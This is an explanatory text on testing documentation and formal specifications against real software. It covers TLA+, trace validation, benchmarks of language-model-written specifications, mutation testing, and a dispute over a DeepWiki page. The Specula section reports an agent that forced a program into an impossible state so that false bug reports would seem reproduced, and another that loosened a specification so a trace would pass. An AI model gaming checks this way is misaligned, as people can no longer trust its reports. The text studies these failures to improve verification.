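### Tests to repeat after every change

Some documentation contains its own tests. Python's doctest tool finds examples in documentation that look like an interactive Python session, runs each command and compares the result with the output shown on the page. The Rust language's standard tools compile and run the code examples in a library's documentation. Google Cloud tests whole procedures in this way by running its tutorials daily.

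If an example passes, the program still does what it did when the author wrote the example. But if the author copied the example from the program's output, they may have copied a bug, and the test will then fail when someone fixes it. These tests also don't check the prose around the examples.

Contract tests check the interfaces that programs use to exchange data over the web. The contract lists the requests a client may send and the form of the replies. For the file-sharing service, it might say that a request to create a link returns the link's address and an expiry date. The test sends that request to the real service and checks that the reply contains both. In one common arrangement, the client's developers record the parts of each reply that their program needs, and the server's developers test for those parts before every release. If the contract only requires a date, the test will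 pass whether the link expires after 24 hours or 72, so the contract has to state the period if it matters.

A tester can also run two implementations on the same inputs and look for differences. This is useful when a team replaces an old program and nobody has a complete description of it. If one program reads "03/04/2026" as 3 April and the other as 4 March, at least one is wrong, or the specification leaves the order of day and month undefined. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two programs can share a mistake, especially if the same person or model wrote both.

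The comparison can also test a generated page. Someone who has not seen the original code writes a second program from the page alone, and the tester compares the two programs. The differences point to places where the page is wrong or incomplete. Bae and colleagues did something similar when they had a model rewrite deleted functions from documentation, then ran the projects' existing tests on the result.

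### States, steps and invariants

Each of these tests follows one sequence of events. Programs that do many things at once may fail only when events happen in a particular order, and there can be too many orders to try by hand. For such systems, engineers sometimes write a formal specification in a mathematical language, so that a tool can explore the possible orders.

TLA+ is a language for describing a system's states and the steps it may take from one state to another. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies use it to check critical systems, according to Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*. Their simplest example is a spinlock, which stops two threads from using the same thing at once. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program.)

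A simplified specification of a spinlock could have two threads, A and B, each of which is idle, waiting or holding the lock. At the start, both are idle and the lock is free. After that, the specification permits three kinds of step:

- An idle thread may start waiting.
- A waiting thread may take the lock if it is free.
- A thread that holds the lock may release it and become idle.

An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. For the spinlock, the obvious invariant is that at most one thread holds the lock. A model checker (the "model" is the formal specification, not a language model) tests invariants by starting from the initial state and following every permitted step until it finds no new states. The spinlock has eight reachable states, and none of them has both threads holding the lock.

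Suppose the writer forgets the words "if it is free". TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, would report a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden state. The shortest has four steps: A waits, B waits, A takes the lock, and B takes the lock.

Invariants rule out bad states but don't require anything useful to happen. A lock that no thread could ever take would satisfy the invariant. Liveness properties require that something eventually happens, for example that every thread that takes the lock eventually releases it, and they need a separate check.

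The number of states grows very quickly as a specification gets larger, so engineers usually check a small version with two or three servers or threads. That check will miss an error that occurs only with four servers. Even thorough model checking explores only the specification, and the real system might behave quite differently.

### Finding the first forbidden step

Trace validation compares the specification with the real system. Engineers first instrument the code, which means adding statements that log each action and the values it changes. They run the system and collect the trace. A tool then tries to follow the trace through the specification, one step at a time. Suppose a run of the spinlock produced this trace:

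1. A starts waiting.
2. A takes the lock.
3. B starts waiting.
4. B takes the lock.

The specification permits the first three steps but forbids the fourth, because A has not released the lock. The code may really let both threads hold the lock at once, which would be a serious bug. It may have a legitimate way to hand over the lock that the specification leaves out. Or A may have released the lock, but the logging statement is missing or ran late. The trace shows where to look, but an engineer still has to find out which explanation is right.

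ACM SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (May 2026) describes two such mismatches in a specification that Claude Sonnet wrote for ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. The servers elect a leader by sending each other votes. In one mismatch, ZooKeeper replaces a server's old vote when the server changes it, but the specification kept both votes. The specification could therefore reach states with extra votes that never occur in ZooKeeper, and any later step that counted votes could go wrong.

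The same specification was too strict elsewhere. Each election round has a number, and a ZooKeeper server that receives a message from a later round first raises its own number and then processes the message. Claude's specification didn't let a server process such a message, although ZooKeeper servers do so in every election.

A trace can have thousands of steps, and a tool that stops at the first forbidden one leaves the rest unchecked. The article's method therefore cuts each trace into single steps, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after, and checks them separately. This gives a pass rate for each action. One action, which takes a particular kind of lock in the Asterinas operating system, had no steps to check because the program never used that lock during the recorded run. A single overall percentage could easily have hidden this gap.

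### How well models describe real systems

Cheng, Tang and colleagues developed SysMoBench to measure whether language models can write TLA+ specifications of real programs. The version they published in September 2025 covers eleven systems, from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. They include locks from Asterinas, ZooKeeper's leader election, and Etcd's version of Raft. (Etcd is a database that stores settings for other software, and Raft is a published method for keeping several servers' records in agreement.)

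The benchmark has four measures. The syntax score shows whether the text is valid TLA+. The runtime score is the share of the specification's actions that TLC could run without errors. Conformance is the share of actions logged in the real code that the specification reproduced without a mismatch. The invariant score is the share of required properties that held. A specification must pass the first two checks to receive the other two scores.

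Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each used three methods. In the first, the model received the code and a list of actions to include or leave out. In the second, it translated the code statement by statement. In the third, it received only traces, and this method never produced a specification that ran properly. Each combination had five attempts, with up to three rounds of corrections, and only the best attempt counted.

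| System | Method | Model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Code and action list | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spinlock | Code and action list | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft | Code and action list | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd Raft | Translation | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
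| PGo queue | Translation | All four | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The other three models did not reach the conformance-scoring stage on Etcd Raft, and no model reached it on ZooKeeper. The models' specifications violated 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, compared with 8.3% of the safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

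The PGo queue is a 175-line program that lets several computers share a queue. All four translations of it satisfied every invariant, but none reproduced a single logged action correctly. A specification can therefore satisfy every invariant and still not describe how the program behaves. Another program had generated the queue's code, and Cheng and colleagues point out that its repetitive structure and meaningless variable names gave the models few clues. Length doesn't explain the failure, since the spinlock is slightly longer.

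A good specification can have low conformance. It may combine three small steps into one because the difference doesn't matter, and then fail to match a log that records all three. In a 2026 review of *SysMoBench*, Murat Demirbas asked whether the measure penalizes good abstraction for this reason. SysMoBench's task lists reduce the problem by stating how much detail to include, but the translation method doesn't use those lists.

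The lists also helped the models a great deal. For Etcd, the list named the message types, the four states a server can be in, the order of the election phases and the features to ignore. A. Jesse Jiryu Davis, who writes TLA+ specifications, thought in a review of *SysMoBench* that a person who had worked out those details would have done most of the work. Davis also noted that the largest system in the benchmark is tiny compared with MongoDB, a database with about half a million lines of C++.

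Newer models do better, mostly on the easier measures. ACM SIGOPS reports results for eleven models, nearly all of which write valid TLA+. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. The latest leading models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, though Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants. These conformance scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2025, because the team now checks each step separately.

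The article attributes many of the remaining errors to models reciting what they have read. When the team asked Claude for a specification of Etcd, the result passed the syntax check, ran in TLC and looked polished. But it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, with very little specific to Etcd. A reader who knew Raft might well have approved it. Comparing the specification with traces from Etcd is a good way to catch this kind of error, because Etcd splits its actions differently from the paper.

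### Specula's repair loop

Those scores come from models working without much feedback. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system that gives coding agents the same checks as tools and has them repair their own specifications. Specula works in five stages:

1. The agent reads the code, comments, reported problems and history of changes, and writes invariants, citing evidence for each.
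2. It writes a TLA+ specification with enough detail to test those invariants.
3. It adds logging to the real program, runs it and checks the traces. If the specification forbids a recorded step, the agent repairs the specification or the logging.
4. It model-checks the repaired specification against the invariants.
5. If TLC finds a violation, the agent tries to make the real program do the same thing. If it can't, it may go back to the repairs with what it has learned.

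The fourth stage exists because agents take shortcuts. The easiest way to repair a specification that rejects a trace is to make it permit more behavior. This happened when Specula was working on Kudu, a data storage system that uses Raft. In Kudu, each server keeps a log of changes, and a leader sends the others new entries. To make a trace fit, the agent changed the specification to let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever new entries arrived.

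The repaired specification passed trace validation, but it allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Model checking exposed this error, which violated the invariant that servers never disagree about such entries. In the correct repair, a server overwrites entries only where they conflict with the new ones.

The traces catch a specification that is too strict and the invariants catch one that is too loose, so neither check is enough alone. The invariants may also be wrong. Specula had to repair its specifications for all 48 systems the team tried, and it also revised invariants for 36 and logging for 33. Of the mistakes the conformance checks caught, 60.5% were in the description of the system's steps, 22.2% in the logging and 17.3% in the invariants.

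Specula found 249 bugs in those 48 systems, 207 of them new. The team reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of the paper, so the evidence for most of the 249 still comes only from Specula's own tests. Those tests are fairly strong evidence, because Specula doesn't count a violation as a bug until it has tried to reproduce it in the real program. The latest version reported 136 bugs in 14 systems and reproduced the faulty behaviour in all of them, although two had no serious consequences.

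One of the bugs was in libgomp, a library that helps programs split their work among threads. A thread could be woken to do a task, go back to sleep without doing it, and leave the whole program stuck. The bug had been there for about five years and appeared only when the threads acted in an unusual order. The run that found this bug and a second one took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

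To see how much the loop contributes, the team ran Specula and two simpler agents on five systems, using Claude Opus 4.8 for all three.

| Agent | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| With the official TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| With Specula | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% | 10 |

The team that built Specula also built the benchmark behind the first two columns, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they would be on an independent benchmark. The bug counts are harder to dismiss. The loop also depends on a capable model. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bug reports reached the final stage. The agent honestly tried to reproduce 33 of them and then dropped them. For the other six, it forced the running program into an impossible state so that the test would seem to succeed. The team did not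 see Opus 4.8 do this under the same instructions.

A full check of one system took about 1.5 to 10 hours and cost $19 to $168, with a median cost of $57. Cheng and colleagues compare this with their earlier work on ZooKeeper and Asterinas, where writing the specifications by hand took months. Specula is much slower than a service that writes forty pages in ten minutes, but it runs its output against the program it describes.

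*AgentRFC* (2026) tests the protocols AI agents use to communicate. It checks eleven invariants one at a time, so that the first failure doesn't hide the others, and replays each counterexample against a live implementation.

### Specifications written from English

Often there is no code yet, and the model has only a description in English. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested this case in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (June 2026). They gave the English comments from each of 26 existing specifications to 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tried four prompting methods, with 650 runs for each.

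At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid syntax and 8.6% passed the model checker, but these figures come from different methods. The first method showed the model three examples, and the second also led it through the parts of a specification in order. The other two methods gave it part of the real specification to complete.

Only the guided method had any passes, but the researchers classify between 97% and 99% of the failures under the other three methods as problems with files, modules and the test environment. For instance, TLC often couldn't find another module that the specification referred to. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about the specifications themselves. The counts for the guided method are also inconsistent. The paper lists 56 passes and 122 failures in TLC, a total of 178, but says that only 162 specifications had valid syntax and that only those went on to TLC.

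The researchers also tried five proprietary models with the three-example method. GPT-5 wrote valid syntax for all 26 descriptions, and 7 of its specifications passed TLC. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote valid syntax for 23, and 1 of its specifications passed. The paper's statement that only guided prompts succeed is therefore true only of the open-weight models.

A follow-up, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, July 2026), tested six newer models on a larger collection of 100 descriptions. Of the specifications written by the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 87% had valid syntax and 16% passed TLC. For GPT-5, the figures were 89% and 4%.

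Mismatched names explain part of the gap. TLC needs a settings file that refers to parts of the specification by name, and the models had to guess those names from the description. Among the three strongest models, 64% of the failures were well-formed specifications whose names didn't match the file, and some of these specifications may have been good. When Opus 4.5 was given the names, its pass rate rose to 26%.

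Some passes meant very little. The three strongest models had 30 passes in 300 runs. In nine of those passes, the specification never left its initial state, so nothing happened that could violate a property. In another nine, the only property checked was that each variable held the right type of value, such as a number rather than a list. That leaves 12 meaningful passes, or 4% of the runs.

The researchers also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is hard to interpret. They counted a pass as meaningful only if TLC failed when they reran it with each invariant replaced by TRUE. But TRUE holds in every state, so a sound specification with a useful invariant should normally pass the second run too.

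Neither study had a running system to compare the results with, so a specification could pass without describing a program anyone uses. It only had to satisfy certain properties, some of them trivial. Both studies also used models that are now several versions old, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Traces record what the system did, so checking a specification against them can't show whether it also permits things the system should never do. A specification that permits everything would pass every such check. More traces cover more of the code but don't solve this problem. Davis points out that the recorded behaviours are a tiny part of what the code can do, that model checking explores a different part of what the specification permits, and that nobody has a good way to estimate how much lies outside both.

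Mutation testing looks for specifications that are too permissive. The tester introduces a small fault into the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a condition, and checks the resulting program, called a mutant, against the specification. If the mutant still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too permissive.

The table compares several mutants, or broken versions, of the invented client from the start of this section with two descriptions of it. The first is the page's original sentence, "After a server error, the client retries up to three times". The second is the tester's replacement, which gives the waiting times and excludes POST requests.

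| Broken client | Original sentence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Retries ten times | Violated | Violated |
| Never retries | Satisfied | Violated |
| Retries without waiting | Satisfied | Violated |
| Repeats POST requests too | Satisfied | Violated |
| Also retries after error 404 (page not found) | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The original sentence rules out only the first of these faults. The replacement is much stronger, but neither sentence mentions 404 errors, so a client could keep requesting a page that doesn't exist and still match the specification. If that matters to readers, the tester can run the real client against a server that returns 404 and add a sentence describing the result.

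Formal specifications can have the same weakness. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) studies Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification alongside the code and a tool tries to prove that the two agree. One example is a program that returns the items that two lists share. Its specification requires every item in the result to be in both lists. If somebody deletes the lines that add items to the result, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still proves it correct because an empty list contains no item that breaks the rule. The specification also needs to require every shared item to appear in the result.

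Amaral and colleagues built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change and ran it on 794 real Dafny programs. They examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. A mutant can also survive because the change makes no difference. Reversing the order of an addition, for example, leaves the answer the same, so no specification should reject it.

Researchers deal with harmless mutants in different ways. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) keeps only the mutants that fail the program's existing tests. This removes the harmless ones, but also any real faults the tests miss, which may be the faults a good specification would be most useful for catching. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) starts with mechanical changes and, where necessary, asks a language model for subtler faults, such as a loop that stops one item too early.

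The share of mutants that a specification rejects can be misleading. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses 33 mutants of a small function that changes the case of a letter. Two of them behave exactly like the original, so even a perfect specification can't score 100%. An empty specification, which requires nothing of the code, scored 9% because the proof tool failed on some of the broken code for an unrelated reason.

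A tester can also leave the code alone and invent wrong outputs. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs for a given input and counts how many the specification rejects. In one of its examples, a function returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. For the list 3, 9, 4, that specification would accept the correct output, 9, but also 4, 10 or a million. This method suits written documentation well because it needs no access to the code. A reader of "links expire after a few days" can ask whether the sentence would be true if links expired after 2, 5 or 9 days.

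*TestSuiteBench* (2026) studies tests that coding agents write from a specification, and sorts the surviving mutants by cause. The specification may omit the behaviour, describe it ambiguously or get it wrong, or it may be clear and the tests too weak. With the retry client, a mutant that repeats requests after error 404 survives because the page doesn't mention that error. If a mutant that waits ten seconds between requests survived a test of the replacement sentence, the page would be correct, but the tester would have forgotten to compare the times in the log.

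## When the code does not show what was intended

Even trace validation can only show whether a description matches what a program does, not whether the people responsible meant the program to do it. A description can therefore pass every test against the running system and still mislead someone who acts on it.

Intent covers both what maintainers mean a system to do and what they are willing to support, and the two can differ. A maintainer halfway through a new feature means to finish it but won't help anyone use it yet. A company may regret an old feature but still support it because customers rely on it. Suppose a page accurately describes an accounting program's option to export records in a certain format, but the maintainers have decided to remove that option next month. A business that plans its archive around the export will have to start again in a few weeks.

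### The Codebook extension

Codebook, the spell checker for code, works inside editors, usually through an add-on called an extension. Its maintainer, blopker, first built it for the editor Zed. Volunteers then added support for other editors, but not for the popular VS Code. DeepWiki nevertheless described a VS Code extension and recommended it as the main way to install Codebook.

In a Hacker News discussion, blopker complained that this extension didn't exist. Another participant replied that the repository had a folder for it. The folder contained a README with installation instructions and a code file that looked like at least a first prototype. The participant asked whether blopker had forgotten starting it, and later added that blopker had committed the code personally.

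Others defended blopker. One pointed out that a change log in the same folder marked the extension as unreleased, so DeepWiki should not have published installation instructions for it. Another said that files can be unfinished, internal or abandoned, and that "this is why we need maintainers". In a later post, blopker acknowledged that the code existed but explained that the extension was unpublished, unsupported and didn't work. The post also describes the critic as someone who worked on DeepWiki, but blopker was only assuming this.

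The two sides were arguing about different claims.

| Claim | What settles it | Answer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a VS Code extension exists | The repository | Yes |
| The extension works | Installing and running that version | No, according to blopker |
| Users should install it | The maintainer's word or the official documentation | No |

blopker's statement that the extension didn't exist was false of the code but true of the product. The files the critic found settled the first claim and neither of the others. Nobody in the discussion reported trying to run the extension, so the evidence on the second claim is blopker's word. That is good evidence from the person who wrote the code, though a test would have been better.

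DeepWiki's installation instructions had a basis in the folder's README, but the change log beside it contradicted them, and Codebook's main documentation didn't mention the extension. If a project's installation guide leaves out a way to install it, that is a strong hint that the maintainers don't want people to use that method.

Another participant argued that DeepWiki is for people who might contribute to a project, not for its users. Contributors may well want to know about a half-built extension, so a page on the code's layout could reasonably include it. The argument is weaker for a page that recommends a way to install the program, because people who want to install a program are mostly its users.

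blopker also expected to hear that unfinished code doesn't belong in the main version of a project, and rejected the idea. Few people had ever looked in those folders, and nobody had ever asked about them. LibreOffice's Buck files were similarly harmless until a generated page presented them as important.

The official documentation now covers the extension. Codebook's README for version 0.3.28 has a section headed "VS Code (Unreleased)". The README for version 0.3.42 lists the extension as "Not yet in the Marketplace" (VS Code's extension store) and adds that people can build it themselves to try it. It is unclear whether the dispute prompted these additions, but they make the maintainer's intentions clear to readers and language models. They also change the answers in the table. The extension probably works to some degree now, and a curious user may install it. Anyone who checked DeepWiki's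 original page against the newer README would therefore judge it too leniently.

### When a bug becomes a rule

The code for the Codebook extension was unfinished and was labeled that way in a file. But a bug is usually in finished code that customers already use, with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A programmer types "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", so a customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. A model reads the code and writes, "Orders over £50 qualify for free delivery." Another model uses that sentence to write a test that checks that a £50 order includes a delivery charge, and the test passes. When somebody later corrects the code, the test fails, and the correction looks like a mistake because it contradicts the specification.

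A model may detect a bug and still write it into the specification. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, planted subtle bugs in 50 short programs and had DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, write three formal specifications for each. When the programs kept their original function names, the model detected the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. In a group of well-known but complicated algorithms, it detected the bug in only 9 of 30.

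One program was supposed to recognize palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. It should have started by comparing the first letter with the last, but a bug made it compare the first letter with the marker that ends every piece of text in C. These never match, so the program would reject even "aba". DeepSeek-R1 identified the bug in its reasoning, but still wrote a specification that matched the buggy code, on the grounds that it had "to add annotations based on the code as given".

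Granberry and colleagues write in their introduction that such models almost always describe the intended behaviour, but their detailed results show the opposite for the ordinary instructions. Every piece of reasoning they examined included a statement that the model would follow the code. This changed when the researchers told the model that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour. They give no success rate for the new instructions, but the change suggests that a generator's instructions matter a great deal.

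Asking for intended behaviour only partly solves the problem for a generated site. A page that says the program recognizes palindromes would match the intent but misinform readers about what the program does. The most useful page would say that the program appears to be meant to recognize palindromes but rejects all of them, probably because of a bug.

AI-written tests have the same problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model's test expected "false" when the model was given buggy code and "true" when it was given the correct code.

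In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in the code changed by 145 pull requests to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. In one case, the fault made an ordinary call to a SciPy function raise an error, and Claude's test passed only if it did.

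| Project | Tests that require the fault | Tests that reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

Most of the other tests either passed on both versions of the code or failed on both, so they gave no information about the fault.

These percentages cover only tests written for code that was already faulty. In a project where most changes are correct, far fewer than one test in six would require a bug. The faults were also artificial, and Haiku is a small model. A stronger model might recognize more faults, although Charoosaei and colleagues suspect it might also be better at following the instruction to write a test that passes.

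That instruction causes much of the problem. These tools normally accept a test only if it passes on the current code, so if the code has a bug, they rewrite or discard any test that reveals it. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the tests that revealed bugs only because they kept some that ordinary tools would have discarded. They recommend treating a failed test as a sign of a possible bug in the code, and checking a test's expected values against the specification or the description of the change.

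The team also followed the bad tests through later versions of the projects, putting the same fault back into each version. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still required the fault at the end. Nearly all the rest dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This shows that ordinary development rarely corrects such a test by accident, but not how long a real bug would survive, since the researchers kept restoring theirs.

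### One misunderstanding in three places

Often a single model writes the specification, the code and the tests. Suppose a company asks for a program that deletes accounts after a year without activity, meaning accounts that nobody has logged in to. The model's specification instead defines activity as making a purchase, the code deletes accounts on that basis, and the tests check that it does. Comparing the three reveals no mistake, but customers who log in every week lose their accounts if they haven't bought anything for a year.

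Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied how well models test their own faulty code. They collected wrong solutions to programming exercises from five models. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as its faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the exercise description alone.

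With both the description and the code, the model detected only about 2 percentage points more faults than with the code alone, which suggests that it largely ignored the description when it had the code. Asking it to reason step by step or check its answers did not close the gap either. On one set of exercises, the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vaguer, and these on their own still led to better tests for finding bugs than the full description and the code together.

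Even with a new conversation, three-quarters of the faults still escaped detection. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a task in which a model's program and a separately generated specification contained the same error. It also cites evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI wrote better tests when it worked from a written description, but that people still had to check the expected results.

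*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) provides the best evidence against worrying too much about shared misunderstandings. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services, five times each, from precise lists of ten requirements. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so there was no shared misreading to find. The model's own tests were less complete than its code. When Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, those tests detected 85% of them on average. A second copy of the same model, starting without the first copy's conversation, detected 95%. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, detected 85%, so in this one comparison a fresh start helped more than a different model.

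These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones, because Konstantinou and colleagues kept only faulty programs, while the builder in Sion and April's study produced none. A strong model with precise requirements probably misreads them rarely, but if it does, its own tests are a poor safeguard. Neither study covers a case like the deleted accounts, because both treated the written task as correct. If the task's writer didn't say what "activity" means, no comparison with the task will reveal it.

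To study how models handle such gaps, Sion and April deliberately left several points in one specification open, such as whether uppercase and lowercase letters outside the basic English alphabet count as the same. The second Claude raised that question in most runs when it read the specification before seeing any code, but never when it read the two together. The code had to treat those letters some way, and a reader who sees working code may not realize that nobody chose how it should behave. Sion and April therefore suggest having a person approve a short list of what the program must demonstrate before a person or model writes the program.

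### Deciding which side is wrong

Suppose that, according to the file-sharing service's official manual, links last seven days, but the program deletes them after 72 hours. The checker first makes sure that the manual covers the same version of the program and that nobody has changed the limit in a settings file. If the mismatch remains, either the manual or the code could be wrong, and the checker cannot tell which from those two sources alone.

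The same doubt can apply to code that people assume is correct. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a model wrote a specification from a function's description without seeing the code. An automatic checker then found that the function, which came from a set of reference solutions, violated the specification. The researchers reported the mismatch to the collection's maintainers, who could correct either the description or the code.

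For the file-sharing service, the checker needs evidence of what the maintainers decided.

| What the checker finds | Likely conclusion | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes: "Links now expire after 72 hours" | The manual is out of date | A later release may have reversed the change |
| A maintainer's reply to a complaint: "This is a bug, links should last a week" | The code is wrong | The maintainers may have changed their minds since |
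| A user's complaint with no reply | None | It shows only what one user expected |
| A standard that the project promises to follow, requiring seven days | The code breaks the promise | The project may have announced an exception |
| A test that expects 72 hours | None yet | Somebody may have copied the number from the code |

Where evidence of intent comes from matters more than how much of it there is. A generated page, a comment and a test may all give the figure as 72 hours because a model took it from the same line of code, in which case they are no better evidence of intent than that line. A maintainer's memory of the decision is stronger evidence than all three together.

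The code's history can lead to that person. In another discussion on Hacker News, a programmer described reworking a large codebase in which every saved change included the number of the request behind it, and those numbers led to the people who knew the business rules. Another participant warned that when AI agents write the code, there is nobody to ask why it works as it does. A third labels each change with an identifier for the conversation with Claude, so that the reasons can be looked up later. This is useful as long as the reader separates what the person asked for from what Claude decided without being asked, because only the person's request is direct evidence of intent.

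If the written evidence runs out, the checker has to ask the maintainers what they intended. A busy maintainer who is asked "Do links expire after 72 hours?" may look at the code and say yes, so it is better to ask for a decision: "Is 72 hours a promise, or is it a mistake?" The maintainers may never have thought about it, in which case there is no intent to discover and they have to choose. Until they do, the checker can write: "Links currently expire after 72 hours. The manual gives the limit as seven days, and the maintainers have not said which is correct."

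### When behaviour matters more than intent

Some programmers object that the code is the only specification that counts. One participant in the same discussion called the code "a canonical source of truth for the behaviour of a system". Others replied that a specification describes what the software should become, and that the C programming language has one specification and many implementations. If each implementation were its own specification, none could have a bug.

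The objection is much stronger for people who have to use the software as it is. Knowing that the maintainers meant a shared link to last a week doesn't help someone whose link stops working after 72 hours. A programmer who connects another program to the service has to allow for what it does, bugs included. Hyrum's law is the observation that if a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it visibly does, regardless of its documentation. Workroom Productions similarly recommends DeepWiki to testers who are exploring what a team has delivered, rather than checking what people expected of it.

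For these users, the system's behaviour is the better authority on what happens today, and testing the running system shows that behaviour more reliably than reading the code does.

Intent matters to customers who want to know whether a behaviour will last. A customer's program that relies on a bug, like a test that requires one, works until somebody fixes the bug, and then it breaks. Sometimes so many customers rely on a bug that the maintainers decide to keep it, which makes the old behaviour an intended rule.

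Intent also matters when someone has made a promise. Under the current code, the customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery, whatever the shop intended. But if the shop advertised free delivery on orders of £50 or more, the customer can ask for a refund of the delivery charge, and the code's behaviour would be a poor reason to refuse.

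## Asking a model directly or reading a published page

Most people who can open a generated page can also put their question straight to a model. Some programmers think they should, at least when nobody has checked the page. Their argument has four premises:

1. An unchecked generated page is a stored answer from a model, so it adds no evidence to what the reader could get by asking.
2. A fresh answer can come from a newer model and cover the reader's own version of the system.
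3. The reader can follow up, ask for the exact lines of code and compare several models.
4. A wrong answer in a private conversation misleads one person, while a wrong page misleads everyone who believes it.

The fourth premise comes from Codebook's maintainer, blopker, who doesn't mind people exploring code with a model because the damage from a chatbot's misinformation is "limited to one person". DeepWiki had put misinformation about thousands of projects where search engines and bots could find it. Another programmer preferred asking a model because people mostly care about a codebase when they are changing or running it, and by then they can have a coding agent open to answer questions.

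### Where developers look first

Remarks like these give a reason for asking a model but don't show how many people do. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask AI, so at least 53% do both. For specific answers, 72% said they turn to colleagues, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation.

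Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey from February that asked almost 900 people where they start when they need to learn something. AI came first for 39% of mid-career developers and 36% of those early in their careers. Among experienced developers, 30% started with technical documentation and 29% with AI. Only 1% used AI alone. OpenAI helped design the survey and sells one of the main alternatives to documentation, but the findings were not very favorable to its products, as 38% named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI.

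Most developers' trust seems to depend on whether they can check the answer. In the main 2026 survey, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 12% don't trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trust it for important decisions. Stack Overflow (2026) presents this as a huge rise in trust, from 31% of respondents to more than 87%. Much of the rise probably comes from a change in the question. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% didn't trust the accuracy of AI output. Someone who trusts only what they can verify could easily have been among that 46%, but counts towards the 87% in the 2026 survey.

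These surveys also don't sample developers at random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A developer who asks a model everything and never visits Stack Overflow is less likely to see the survey, so the true share who ask a model first could be higher. The published figures don't separate generated documentation from human-written documentation either.

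### What the model has in front of it

The first premise is correct, since publishing an unchecked sentence doesn't make it any more likely to be true. But DeepWiki's model had the project's files when it wrote the page, and a chatbot may not have them. Someone who rejects the page and asks a chatbot to answer from memory could easily replace a mediocre answer with a worse one.

Suppose the owner of the file-sharing service asks how long shared links last in version 4.2. The model could answer in three ways.

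| The model works from | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Needs nothing from the reader | Gives an old limit, or one that is common in similar programs |
| A web search | Can find recent release notes and maintainers' replies | Repeats a false page, or misses an important one |
| The code | Can quote the lines in the reader's version | Misreads them, or describes code that never runs |

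A model can answer well from memory about software that thousands of people have written about. It has much less information about a small project, and none about a change made after its training data ended. The answer also comes without a source the reader can open. If the model offers one afterwards, it may have searched for a source that fits the answer it already gave.

A web search solves the problem of outdated training data but makes the answer depend on what other people have published. In December 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that Google's AI summary had described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* as real, with directors, a plot and a release date that had already passed. The details came from a wiki where fans make up films, which was openly labelled as fiction. Some people objected when Willison called this a hallucination, because the model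 had faithfully summarized a page it was given, but the reader is misled either way. Search systems have improved since then, but a generated specification with one wrong default should be harder to recognize than a wiki that openly describes its films as imaginary.

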